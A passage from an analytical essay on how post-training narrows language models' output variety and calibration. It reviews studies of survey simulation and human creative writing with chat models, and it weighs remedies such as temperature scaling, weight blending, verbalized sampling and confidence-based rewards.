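The chat models' advantage also depended on how much people disagreed. Hu, Baumann and colleagues measured disagreement by normalized entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when answers split evenly. Post-training improved scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, which on a yes/no question is a split of roughly 76 to 24. On more divisive questions, which are often the ones pollsters most want to ask, the base models did better.

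The base models may have done well on divisive questions partly because their predictions were vague. A model that always predicts an even split will score very well whenever people split evenly, and several base models did barely better overall than such a model would. Llama 3.1 70B's base version scored only 1.2.

The team also tried to separate the effects of post-training on the score. It estimated a loss of 1.74 points from narrower predictions, outweighed by a gain of 6.46 from the chat model's other improvements, which it attributes mainly to better instruction-following. Some of that gain probably came from letting chat models write percentages rather than from training.

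OLMo-2 provides a cleaner test of preference training, because the team scored its checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning and again after DPO, using written percentages both times:

| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | −11.4 | −19.6 |
| OLMo-2-13B | −20.5 | 9.4 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 11.3 | 19.8 |

DPO made the smallest model worse at predicting a spread of answers and the two larger ones much better. So preference training doesn't consistently damage this ability, at least when the model can give the spread as numbers.

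Another option is to train on human behaviour. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, scored 8.5, compared with 1.2 for the base model and 16.6 for the chat version. Its 8-billion-parameter counterpart, Minitaur, scored 14.5, far ahead of both the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B. In a related test by Hu and colleagues, a blend of base and chat weights scored 20.4, slightly above the 18.2 of the chat model used in the blend.

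None of these models is a reliable substitute for a survey. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet's predictions were closer to an even split than to the human answers. Its score fell by 3.1 points when it simulated a specific group instead of the general population. Across the five best models, the largest drop was 9.9 points, for groups defined by how religious they were. The best models often did worse than an even split on manipulative personality traits, belief in conspiracies and the ratings people gave to jokes. Hu, Baumann and colleagues suggest that alignment training may discourage models from expressing such views. That is plausible for manipulative traits and conspiracy beliefs, but a model can misjudge what people find funny for many other reasons.

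### Who can use a base model

A developer that sells only chat models still has the base model it made them from. It can draft training data with the base model and revise it with a chat model, so the chat model's less varied outputs needn't hold back the developer's next model. Rivals that train on the chat model's answers get less varied data.

An outside customer usually can't buy the base version of a leading closed model, but a much smaller open one may be enough for generating data. The version of BARE that reached 33% used an 8-billion-parameter base model, which can run on a single graphics card. None of the ways of prompting GPT-4o alone got above 25%. Writing 1,000 examples is also a one-off job, so the customer doesn't need to run a reliable service. Most people who want to fine-tune a model already have the skills to generate data this way.

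Licences can be a bigger obstacle. OpenAI's terms have long barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. A company could probably use GPT-4o to revise examples for its own spam filter, but not for a rival chatbot. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 allows developers to train other models on its output, provided the name of any model they release begins with "Llama". A customer who wants to build a general-purpose model may therefore have to use open models for both drafting and revising. In the GSM8K experiment, doing so reduced accuracy from 35.8% to 29.8%, a larger drop than replacing base drafts with chat drafts caused.

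## Brainstorming and creative writing

When people brainstorm or write with a chat model, duplicate ideas are spread among users who don't see one another's work, so someone who gets a good idea from the model can't tell how many others got the same one. A developer generating training data, by contrast, can count the duplicates in its own files.

### Essays written with a base model and with InstructGPT

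Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, came closest to isolating the effect of feedback training on what people write. They hired 38 experienced writers to produce short opinion essays on questions such as what students most need to learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with the base model GPT-3 and one with a version of InstructGPT, each on a different topic. With either model, the writer could press tab to see five continuations, then accept, edit or ignore them. The team collected 100 essays from each setting.

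The writers used both models about equally. They accepted a suggestion about 70% of the time, and the models wrote roughly a third of the text. Greater reliance on one model is therefore unlikely to explain a difference in variety between the two groups.

To compare content, Padmakumar and He had a chat model summarise each essay as a list of about seven key points. They measured how much the wording of these lists overlapped within a topic, and how many of the points and phrases in each collection were distinct:

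| Measure | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between essays' key points (0 to 1) | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Distinct key points | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| Distinct five-word phrases | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

The InstructGPT essays were more alike than those in either other group, and chance would not easily explain the difference. But the loss was modest. A hundred essays contain roughly 690 key points, and the InstructGPT group made about 44 fewer distinct points per hundred essays than people writing alone, or less than one for every two essays.

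GPT-3, the base model, had no statistically significant effect on similarity, but essays written with it fell between the other two groups on every measure in the table. Essays written with InstructGPT overlapped more than essays written alone, and about a third of that increase also appeared with GPT-3. With only 100 essays per group, a small effect of GPT-3 could easily have gone undetected.

The lost variety came from the text InstructGPT supplied. Each set of five suggestions it offered had more overlap than GPT-3's (0.20 against 0.11 on the overlap measure), while the parts people wrote themselves were about equally varied with either model. The loss should therefore be larger when the model writes the whole text.

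The InstructGPT model in the experiment, text-davinci-003, had been through supervised fine-tuning as well as human feedback, and it came from a newer base model than the GPT-3 it was compared with. The experiment is good evidence that some part of post-training made the essays more alike, but weaker evidence that human feedback did.

Suggesting text to writers is also a rare case where the chat model lacks its usual advantage. Writers accepted GPT-3's suggestions as often as InstructGPT's, probably because continuing someone's text is what a base model learns to do. But acceptance rates don't measure how good the finished essays were, and most people now ask a chat model for ideas or whole drafts, which base models do much less well.

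### Better stories that resemble one another

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people write eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. About a third worked alone. The rest could ask GPT-4 for three-sentence starting ideas, with some limited to one idea and others to five. Six hundred evaluators each rated six stories without knowing which writers had had help. Their ratings of "usefulness" covered how well a story suited its audience and how likely it was to become a publishable book.

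| Change compared with writing alone | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (0 to 100) | +0.87 | +0.72 |

Similarity rose by less than one point, but that is 9–11% of the 8.1-point range in scores among stories written alone. It is unclear whether a reader would notice the increase.

Doshi and Hauser first measured writers' creativity by asking them for ten words as different from one another as possible. Access to five ideas helped low scorers most, raising the novelty of their stories by 10.7% and ratings of how well written the stories were by up to 26.6%. High scorers gained very little because evaluators already liked their stories.

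*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) found a similar tradeoff when stories passed through repeated revisions. Raters gave AI-only chains of revisions an average creativity score of 5.10, compared with 4.35 for human-only chains, but the human stories were much less alike. The difference in variety shrank somewhat with further revisions.

Losses of diversity are much larger when people submit the model's idea largely unchanged. In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch reanalysed earlier experiments in which each participant submitted one idea. In one, people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users shared concepts with others. HR Dive reports that nine people independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle",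 while the ideas of people without ChatGPT were all unique. The toy task is the most striking example from five experiments, so typical losses are probably smaller. Doshi and Hauser's writers had to turn an idea into a story themselves, which gave them more chances to add something of their own.

### A human partner instead of a chatbot

People seldom brainstorm alone at work, so comparing an AI partner with a colleague may be fairer than comparing it with no partner. *Creative or Uncreative Partner* describes an experiment in which 208 participants, made up of 68 pairs of people and 72 people working with OpenAI's GPT-4o, listed unusual uses for everyday objects and wrote short stories. The study has since appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior*, and McAuliffe (2026) interviewed two of the researchers, Clin Lai and Roger Beaty, in *Q&A*.

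People working with GPT-4o listed slightly more uses per object than pairs of people did, about 12 compared with 10. The AI's ideas were about 13 words long, compared with three for people's, and seemed more original until the researchers adjusted for length. The human pairs' ideas differed more from one another, and that lead grew as the pairs kept working together.

People's own ideas were less varied when they worked with GPT-4o than when they worked with a human partner. According to the abstract, the AI "negatively impacted" their contributions. But nobody in the experiment worked alone, so there is no way to tell whether the AI made people's ideas worse or a human partner made them better. In an earlier experiment with 202 students, human pairs came up with more original ideas than people using either ChatGPT or Google, PsyPost reports. A search engine has no preference training, so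 at least part of the gap probably comes from the benefit of working with another person.

This also makes the result compatible with Padmakumar and He's finding that the text people wrote themselves was about as varied whichever model they used. Lasting effects would be harder to reconcile with that finding. Clubic describes a March 2026 study, led by Yiyong Zhou, in which the benefits of ChatGPT faded once people worked alone again, but their ideas still resembled one another one and two months later.

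### Would another developer's model help?

If the problem were only that everyone uses ChatGPT, users could fix it by spreading out over several products. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, tested this with 22 chat models and 102 people. They used three standard creativity tests: listing unusual uses for an object, writing a chain of associated words, and naming ten unrelated words. For the main comparison they kept seven models, each from a different developer. Originality measures how far an answer is from the obvious, and variety is the average distance between two respondents' answers:

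| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Variety, models | Variety, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chain of words | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models did about as well as people, but as a group they were much less varied than people on all three tests.

Some of the gap in variety between models and people comes from the form of the answers. When Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word uses, the models' variety rose to 0.708 and people's to 0.850, which halved the gap. They describe this effect as small, but it is substantial. The remaining gap is large, and form can't explain the results of the other two tests, which have fixed formats.

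Wenger and Kenett also compared the seven unrelated models with five models from Meta's Llama family. Variety was 0.445 across developers and 0.441 within the family. Five models are too few to rule out a modest difference, but there is no sign that a customer would gain much variety by switching companies. Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that it would be foolish not to try five models when brainstorming. Doing so may still produce more variety than asking one model five times, since Jiang and colleagues usually found more overlap within a model than between models. But it won't produce as much variety as asking five people.

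### What these studies can't attribute to human feedback

Of these experiments, only Padmakumar and He's included a base model. The others measured what happens when people use a chat product, so they can't show whether human-feedback training caused the loss of variety.

Any shared source of ideas could have a similar effect. If 200 writers consulted the same book of plots, their stories would probably become more alike. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) lists overlapping web data, similar architectures and the common goal of predicting the next word among the likely causes of similarity between chat models, alongside similar fine-tuning and alignment procedures.

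*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compares training stages using 25 measures that distinguish what models write from how they write it. Models' habits of form and phrasing appeared during supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then changed some of them without making everything uniform. A developer that dropped preference training but kept supervised fine-tuning would therefore keep many of the shared habits. Between 2024 and 2026, each model's own answers became more alike, but different models did not become more like each other.

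### Individual gains and collective losses

Hauser calls the pattern a "classic social dilemma" in KIOS's *Research shows AI can boost creativity for some, but at a cost*. An example with invented numbers shows why. A hundred writers each have a story worth $100. Using a chat model adds $8 to a writer's own story but takes 10 cents off each of the other 99, because readers have already seen something similar. If everyone uses the model, each writer gains $8 and loses $9.90, ending up $1.90 worse off. But a writer who stops using it gives up the $8 and still loses the $9.90, because the other 99 are still using it.

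The seller of the model is paid for the $8 but does not have to pay the $9.90. Customers might all want more varied answers and still have no individual reason to pay more for a model that gave them. Better information would not change their behavior, whereas a buyer who discovered that a model was overconfident would want to avoid the problem.

The experiments support the direction of both effects but not their sizes. Doshi and Hauser measured how much more similar the stories became, but did not measure what readers would pay to avoid this. If the loss per story were 5 cents instead of 10, everyone would gain overall.

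The shared pool of ideas doesn't always narrow. *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* found that after the open image generator Stable Diffusion came out, people who made pictures with AI contributed new ideas faster than those who made them without it. If a tool lets people make many more pictures and keep the best, the total number of new ideas can grow even though the typical picture is more conventional. Image generators are a different technology from chat models, so this finding only partly answers the studies of text.

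### A novelist, an advertising agency and a research group

A novelist loses little from a chat model's lack of variety, because she needs only a few good ideas per book and can reject the bad ones. KIOS reports that the science fiction author Annalee Newitz asked for ideas about an adventure on the open seas and often got the cliché of finding treasure, which a competent novelist would spot at once. She may have little use for the model's ideas anyway. University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most* reports that models outscore the average person on the ten-words test but trail highly creative people by a wide margin, and the most creative writers in Doshi and Hauser's study hardly benefited from a model's ideas. Lack of variety also barely matters if she uses the model to tidy a paragraph or check a timeline.

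People who don't buy chat models may bear more of the burden than those who do. In 2023, the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* had to close online submissions because it was receiving so many AI-written stories. Its editors had to deal with these stories regardless of whether they had bought a chat model themselves.

Sameness does hurt an advertising agency, because its clients want to stand out. Suppose an agency competes with three rivals for a contract, all four use the same model, and the agency pitches the model's most frequent concept. If the model produces that concept 20% of the time, there is a 51% chance that no rival pitches it too. If the model produces it half the time, the chance falls to about 13%. Kellogg Insight's *When It Comes to Creativity, AI Doesn’t Always Have the Answer* quotes Uzzi, who teaches students to brainstorm with AI, making the same point about speed,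 that an advantage is gone if competitors can copy it just as fast.

The agency will probably notice, since it sees its rivals' campaigns. But switching to another developer's chat model would help only a little, and the leading closed developers don't sell base models. The easiest response is to have its staff come up with the concept and the model write the variations. The seller then loses some of the brainstorming to the agency's staff rather than to a rival developer, and keeps the drafting.

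Repeated ideas hurt a research group that samples hundreds of hypotheses even if it has no competitors, because each repeat uses up one of its samples. Such a group still has good reason to use chat models. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) found that ideas from teams of AI agents scored 1.5 standard deviations higher for creativity than those from human teams. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random AI idea would score higher than a random human one about 86% of the time. The AI ideas led because they were more novel, while the two groups' ideas were about equally useful. But a high average score doesn't prevent repetition. Terwiesch told Knowledge at Wharton that anyone who relies on ChatGPT alone will soon run out of ideas.

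The group only needs the right hypothesis to appear somewhere in the list. Suppose a base model would suggest it once in 200 attempts and the chat model once in 2,000. Two hundred samples from the base model have a 63% chance of including it, compared with 10% for the chat model. Reaching 63% with the chat model takes 2,000 samples, which is an alignment tax of 900% by Leike's measure.

The extra sampling may still cost very little. At one cent per hypothesis, the extra 1,800 samples cost $18, and software can remove most of the duplicates before anyone reads them. Testing a single hypothesis in a laboratory would usually cost far more. But if training has reduced the probability of the right idea to one in a million per sample, the same 63% chance of finding it would cost about $10,000.

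## Cheap remedies and what they cost

Drawing more samples recovers some lost variety but does not reduce overconfidence. Other remedies rescale the model's probabilities, blend its weights with the base model's, or change the prompt or the training. Some of these need only a different prompt, but others only the developer can use.

### Temperature scaling

A language model gives each option a score, z, and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by the same number, T:

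$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and a higher one flattens the probabilities. With two options, the formula divides the log odds by T. A confidence of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1, whose natural log is 2.94. At a temperature of 2.5, the log odds fall to 1.18, or odds of 3.2 to 1, and the confidence falls to about 0.76.

A user finds the right temperature by collecting questions with known answers and picking the T that makes the model's probabilities best fit those answers. If answers given with 95% confidence are correct 76% of the time, T should be about 2.5.

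Temperature scaling divides all of a model's scores by the same positive number, which doesn't change their order, so the highest-scoring answer and the model's accuracy stay the same. This makes the method safe to use, but it also means the method never corrects a wrong answer.

Hu and colleagues point out that the method needs labelled examples for each task. On a harder task, answers with 0.95 confidence might be right only half the time, and a temperature of 2.5 would then leave the model 26 percentage points overconfident on those answers. The user also needs the model's token probabilities, which some providers withhold.

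Raising the temperature can restore some or all of the original distribution, depending on what narrowed it. In the earlier example, a reward for the first answer changed probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.88, 0.07 and 0.05. A temperature of 3.9 brings the first answer back to 0.5 but gives the others 0.26 and 0.24 instead of their original 0.3 and 0.2. If the narrowing came only from raters' preference for typical text, which raises every probability to the same power, a temperature equal to that power would undo it exactly.

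Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this preference in *Verbalized Sampling*. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct, the raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. Equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, so part of the preference may be for better writing.

Many products also let users raise the model's sampling temperature. This applies the formula to each token in turn but restores little variety. When Liu raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5, the share of questions with only one distinct answer fell from 40% to 38%. If a model puts 99.9% probability on one continuation, a temperature of 1.5 lowers that only to 99.0%. Much higher temperatures add variety but also make wrong words more likely at every step.

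### Blending the base and chat weights

A base model and its chat version have the same architecture, so anyone who has both can average them number by number:

$$\theta_{\text{blend}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{chat}}$$

At λ = 0 this is the base model and at λ = 1 the chat model. Blending takes no training and doesn't even need a graphics processor. Hu and colleagues mostly used a version that interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line, but the two gave nearly identical results. For Gemma-3-12B, they were:

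| Model | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | Instruction following | Contest mathematics | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 16.3% | 43.2 |
| Blend, λ = 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.27 | 47.5% | 43.0% | 43.3 |
| Blend, λ = 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% | 55.1% | 58.2 |
| Chat | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 55.8% | 86.4 |

The equal blend was 4.3 points more accurate on MMLU-Pro than the chat model, with half the calibration error. Blending raised Gemma-3-27B's accuracy by 4.1 points, from 47.8% to 51.9%, and also cut its calibration error by about half. Both blends also beat their base models by about 2 points. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training moves the weights into a region that overfits the post-training data and that averaging moves them back out, but they have no formal theory of why a blend should beat both of the models it combines.

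They also conclude that larger models benefit more. That was true of Gemma-3, but in the Qwen2.5 family the 3-billion-parameter model gained up to 5 points, while the 7-billion-parameter model gained less than 3.

On SimBench, which tests simulated survey answers, the blend that scored slightly higher than the chat model it was made from also scored far higher than the base model, at 20.4 against 7.7.

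The paper calls these blends "Pareto-superior", meaning better in at least one respect and worse in none. That is fair for accuracy and calibration on a single test. But the equal blend of Gemma-3-12B would make a poor chatbot, because it lost 30 points on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions such as a word limit.

Llama-3.1-8B lost even more of its ability to follow instructions. On IFEval, which tests this ability, the chat model scored 73.0%, the blend at λ = 0.9 scored 39.2%, and the blend at λ = 0.7 scored 28.8%. Both blends did better than the chat model on other tests. On BIG-Bench Hard, the λ = 0.9 blend scored 51.0% against the chat model's 50.7%, and calibration error fell from 0.20 to 0.07. On the science test GPQA, the λ = 0.7 blend scored 33.0% against the chat model's 29.1%, and calibration error fell from 0.32 to 0.07.

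Safety also declines. The last column of the table shows scores on ToxiGen, which tests whether a model produces toxic text; higher scores are safer. Moving a tenth of the way towards the base model lowered Gemma-3-12B's score by 28 points, about two-thirds of what post-training had added, and repaired only a fifth of the damage to calibration. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 82.8 to 58.1 at the same setting. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed for either model.

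Hu and colleagues argue that a blend adds no new danger, because anyone can already download the base model. For Qwen2.5-7B, the blends scored slightly below the base model's 60.3 on ToxiGen, though the differences are small. The argument is reasonable as a claim about what the public can obtain, but a company choosing a chatbot for its website would compare the blend with the chat model and find the blend much more toxic.

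Blending therefore makes most sense when nobody will chat with the result. A company that sorts documents by reading a model's probabilities could use a blend for that and keep the ordinary chat model for its customers. Blending requires both sets of weights, so companies that use closed models can't do it themselves.

### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling needs only a different prompt. The user asks the model to "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities" instead of asking for a single joke. Zhang and colleagues reason that a narrowed model gives the most likely response to any prompt, so it repeats the same joke when asked for one but gives several different jokes when asked for a range.

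They tested creative writing on models including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 30 responses to each of 100 prompts per task. The diversity score is 100 minus the average similarity of the responses as a percentage:

| Task | One answer per request | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

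Diversity rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. Thirty responses in lists of five make 435 pairs, and 375 of them combine responses from different lists, so the gain doesn't come only from the model avoiding repeats within a list. Two people who send the same request should also get less similar answers.

By this score, most of the gain comes from asking for a list, with or without probabilities. Human raters' judgments of jokes fit this pattern, but for poems and stories they saw little difference between a plain list and single answers, and judged the responses with probabilities clearly more varied. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities had no consistent advantage over simply asking for every answer. On a set of simple questions with up to 100 answers each, adding probabilities lowered GPT-4o's coverage from 92.8% to 87.2% but raised an 8-billion-parameter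 Llama model's from 92.4% to 93.8%.

In a comparison of models at different training stages, *Verbalized Sampling* reports that its prompt recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Outsiders can't check whether the prompt recovers as much in closed models such as GPT-4.1, because these have no public base version. In the creative-writing tests, the larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as the smaller ones.

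The method also helped with training data. Zhang and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 in different ways to write 1,000 competition mathematics problems, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each set. Before fine-tuning, Qwen scored 27.2% on three mathematics tests. Training on problems requested one at a time lowered the score to 26.1%, while problems requested as a plain list raised it to 30.5% and problems requested as a list with probabilities raised it to 32.7%. Customers without a base model for drafting therefore have another way to get varied examples.

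The side effects were mostly small. Average accuracy on factual questions was about the same as with direct prompts. Models refused 97.5% of harmful requests, compared with 98.2% with direct prompts, a difference that could be due to chance. Writing quality fell somewhat with the basic prompt, especially for smaller models, but a variant that tells the model to reason first avoided this loss on larger models. Zhang and colleagues kept the lists short because quality also drops when a model has to write many answers at once.

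The extra cost is close to nothing for someone who wants five ideas, but someone who wants one unusual birthday verse must pay for five and discard four. By Leike's measure, that is a tax of about 400%, although the sum is tiny. The probabilities the model writes beside its jokes are a way to get variety, and they don't correct its confidence in factual claims.

### Preference training that protects variety

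Developers can also try to prevent the loss. Standard preference training often favours the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) instead sets a quality threshold. The preferred example is the answer above the threshold that is least like the model's other answers, and the rejected example is the most typical answer below it. Training then proceeds as in DPO.

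If a model writes ten slogans and six are good enough, but five of those six are versions of one idea, this method rewards the sixth. It aims to make all good answers about equally likely. The extra work is generating and scoring several answers per prompt, and the result depends on a reward model that may score an unusual but excellent slogan as not good enough.

Liu describes two related methods. H-DPO adds a bonus for entropy, the spread of the model's probabilities, and Soft Preference Learning splits up the drift penalty so that a developer can control its parts separately. The reward-tilting formula shows what an entropy bonus does. With a bonus of weight η, the best distribution becomes

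$$\pi(y|x) \propto \left[\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right]^{\beta/(\beta+\eta)}$$

This is the ordinary result at a temperature of 1 + η/β, applied to whole answers instead of one token at a time. In the running example, β and η are both 0.5, so the temperature is 2 and the probabilities become 0.66, 0.19 and 0.15. Two draws now differ 51% of the time, up from 22%.

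The same bonus raises the combined share of the two unrewarded answers from 12% to 34%. That increase is welcome for good slogans but harmful for wrong answers to a medical question. The quality threshold in *Diverse Preference Optimization* is meant to prevent the harmful case.

Liu suggests testing all three methods for repeated answers but has not done so. Differences between existing recipes already show that the loss isn't fixed.

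### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, set out to correct the guessing that right-or-wrong rewards encourage. They had the model state its confidence, q, along with each answer, and subtracted the Brier score from the reward:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has probability p of being right and the model's stated confidence is q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². The second term is zero when q equals p, and the first grows as p rises. When p is 60%, the average reward is 0.36 for a stated confidence of 60% and 0.24 for 95%.

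Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, whereas a well-calibrated answer at 60% confidence would incur an average penalty of 0.24. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score can create the same problem, because its penalties have no upper limit.

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, and then tested it on six other datasets:

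| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other tests, accuracy | Other tests, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On familiar questions, the new reward almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than a point. On other tests, it halved the error to 0.21, which is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

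The trained model also wrote an analysis of its own uncertainty, which raised the average length on HotpotQA from 92 tokens to 249, an increase of 171%. Without the analysis, it used 113 tokens and its error was still just 0.09. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit with about 23% more text on these short answers, and presumably with a smaller percentage increase on long ones.

This experiment repaired damage from right-or-wrong rewards and involved no human preferences. For human feedback, Damani and colleagues point to Leng's team, which included stated confidence when training reward models. Most commercial models get both kinds of training, so a developer might have to correct both. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier penalty and also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

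### How far a repair caps the cost

| Remedy | What it recovers | Main cost | Access needed | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Calibration on one task | Labelled examples | Token probabilities | Wrong answers, most lost variety |
| Blending weights | Part of calibration and variety, some accuracy | Instruction following, safety | Base and chat weights | Up to half or more of the calibration error |
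| Verbalized sampling | Much of the lost variety | Longer output, sometimes quality | The prompt | Overconfidence |
| Diversity-aware preference training | Variety among good answers | More sampling and scoring | The training process | Overconfidence in facts, unless the method also flattens probabilities |
| Confidence rewards | Stated confidence | Extra training, longer output | The training process | Error on unfamiliar tasks, lost variety |

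A cheap remedy limits losses only for those who know about it and use it. Suppose repetitive ideas cost an advertising agency $100 a month, and verbalized sampling would cut that to $40 but add $5 in computing and staff time. An agency that uses it loses $45 a month instead of $100. If only one agency in ten knows about it and uses it, the average loss is still $94.50.

The ceiling is more useful for judging competition between developers. A developer has the weights and probabilities and controls the training, so it can use every remedy in the table, even if its customers have never heard of them. If a rival began winning customers with better calibration or more varied answers, the developer could apply a remedy. Its loss would then be roughly the cost of the remedy plus any remaining harm, as long as it noticed the problem in time.

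This works only if the repair preserves what customers were paying for. An equal blend of Gemma-3-12B doesn't, because its buyers would lose a model that follows instructions. The blend is also no safer than the base model as measured by ToxiGen, so it can't set an upper limit on the cost of keeping a model safe.

Verbalized sampling and confidence rewards fit the argument much better. Verbalized sampling barely changed refusals, and confidence rewards had little effect on accuracy. But the evidence for confidence rewards comes from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on narrow sets of questions, so a leading chat model could lose more accuracy.

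### Why released models still have these problems

If repairs require few resources, it is odd that developers haven't made them, though timing explains a little. The papers on diverse preference optimization, confidence rewards and verbalized sampling all appeared in 2025, and much of the evidence of damage comes from models developed before those papers could have had any influence. *PRISM* (October 2026) still describes post-trained models as returning to a few familiar kinds of answer, but the studies it cites for this are from 2024 and 2025.

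Weak demand is probably more important, because few customers notice overconfidence or repeated ideas. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) notes that most evaluations measure quality or diversity but not both. A team that looks only at quality scores would see any loss of quality from a repair but not the variety it restored.

Some customers also want less variety. A bank would like its support assistant to explain an overdraft fee the same way every time, and a writer who wants more variety can ask for a list of options. A developer serving both might reasonably keep responses less varied by default, although most users will never change that setting.

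The remaining possibility is that the repairs have greater drawbacks at full scale than they did in small experiments. Developers don't publish enough about their training to settle this, but they have their own reason to care about variety, which should have led them to try the repairs. *PRISM* explains that reinforcement learning stalls when a model's attempts at a problem are all alike, because the rewards then contain little new information. In its mathematics and programming experiments, a model trained to produce varied attempts on demand kept its diversity during reinforcement learning, while a conventionally fine-tuned one did not.

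A developer could solve that problem for its own training and still sell a chat model whose answers vary little, because it needs the variety only during training and customers usually judge one answer at a time.

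## When a small average cost still matters

Human-feedback training could improve a model on average and still cost its developer customers or slow its research. The argument for worrying about this goes as follows:

1. An average can hide a large loss in a small part of a model's use.
2. The people who bear that loss can leave for a rival.
3. Some small uses matter more to a developer than the revenue they bring in.
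4. So a low or even negative average cost doesn't settle whether the developer stays competitive.

### The arithmetic of an average

If each use i makes up a share s of all use, and training changes its value by c compared with some stated alternative, the average change is

$$\bar{c} = \sum_i s_i c_i$$

Suppose 90% of uses improve by 10%, 8% don't change and 2% get 40% worse. The average change is 0.90 × 10% + 0.08 × 0% − 0.02 × 40%, a gain of 8.2%. The 40% loss lowers the average by only 0.8 points, so a developer that tracks average satisfaction could easily miss it.

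The first premise is true as arithmetic, but the numbers here are invented, and the real share is hard to find. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that practical guidance, information seeking and writing make up nearly 80% of conversations. Those categories describe what people ask about, not how much variety or calibration they need. For example, a request for writing help could be for a single polite email or for twenty different slogans.

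The training is still worthwhile when the loss is this concentrated. If revenue is proportional to value and the whole losing group leaves, the developer loses 2 points of revenue instead of 0.8 and still earns 7% more than it would without the training. Dropping the training to keep that group would give up a 10% gain on 90% of use.

The result changes if the losing use counts for more than 2%. The other uses gain 9.2% on average, so the total reaches zero when the losing use has a weight of about 19%:

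| Weight of the losing use | Average change |
|---|---|
| 2% | +8.2% |
| 10% | +4.3% |
| 19% | about 0 |
| 30% | −5.6% |

So the argument depends heavily on the third premise. In this example, the losing use must matter more than nine times as much as its share of revenue implies.

### Whether the losing users leave

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike defines a performance tax separately for each capability and argues that customers who care about a capability have a reason to move to a rival without that tax. This argument depends on there being a rival that does better. Customers who want more varied ideas will struggle to find such a rival, since the leading chat models give similar answers and their developers don't sell the base versions.

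The protests over GPT-4o's removal are probably the best example of a minority of users changing a developer's decision. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the company had underestimated how much people valued parts of GPT-4o, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways", according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that customers cancelled subscriptions as well as complaining.

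OpenAI (2026) later said that some paying users had wanted more time to move important uses, such as creative ideation, to the new model. It added that their feedback led to better support for ideation in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Fortune (2026) estimated that the 0.1% of users still choosing GPT-4o each day before its retirement were perhaps 100,000 people.

Both models had been through human-feedback training, so the protests weren't about whether to use it. OpenAI could also satisfy these users without giving up its new model.

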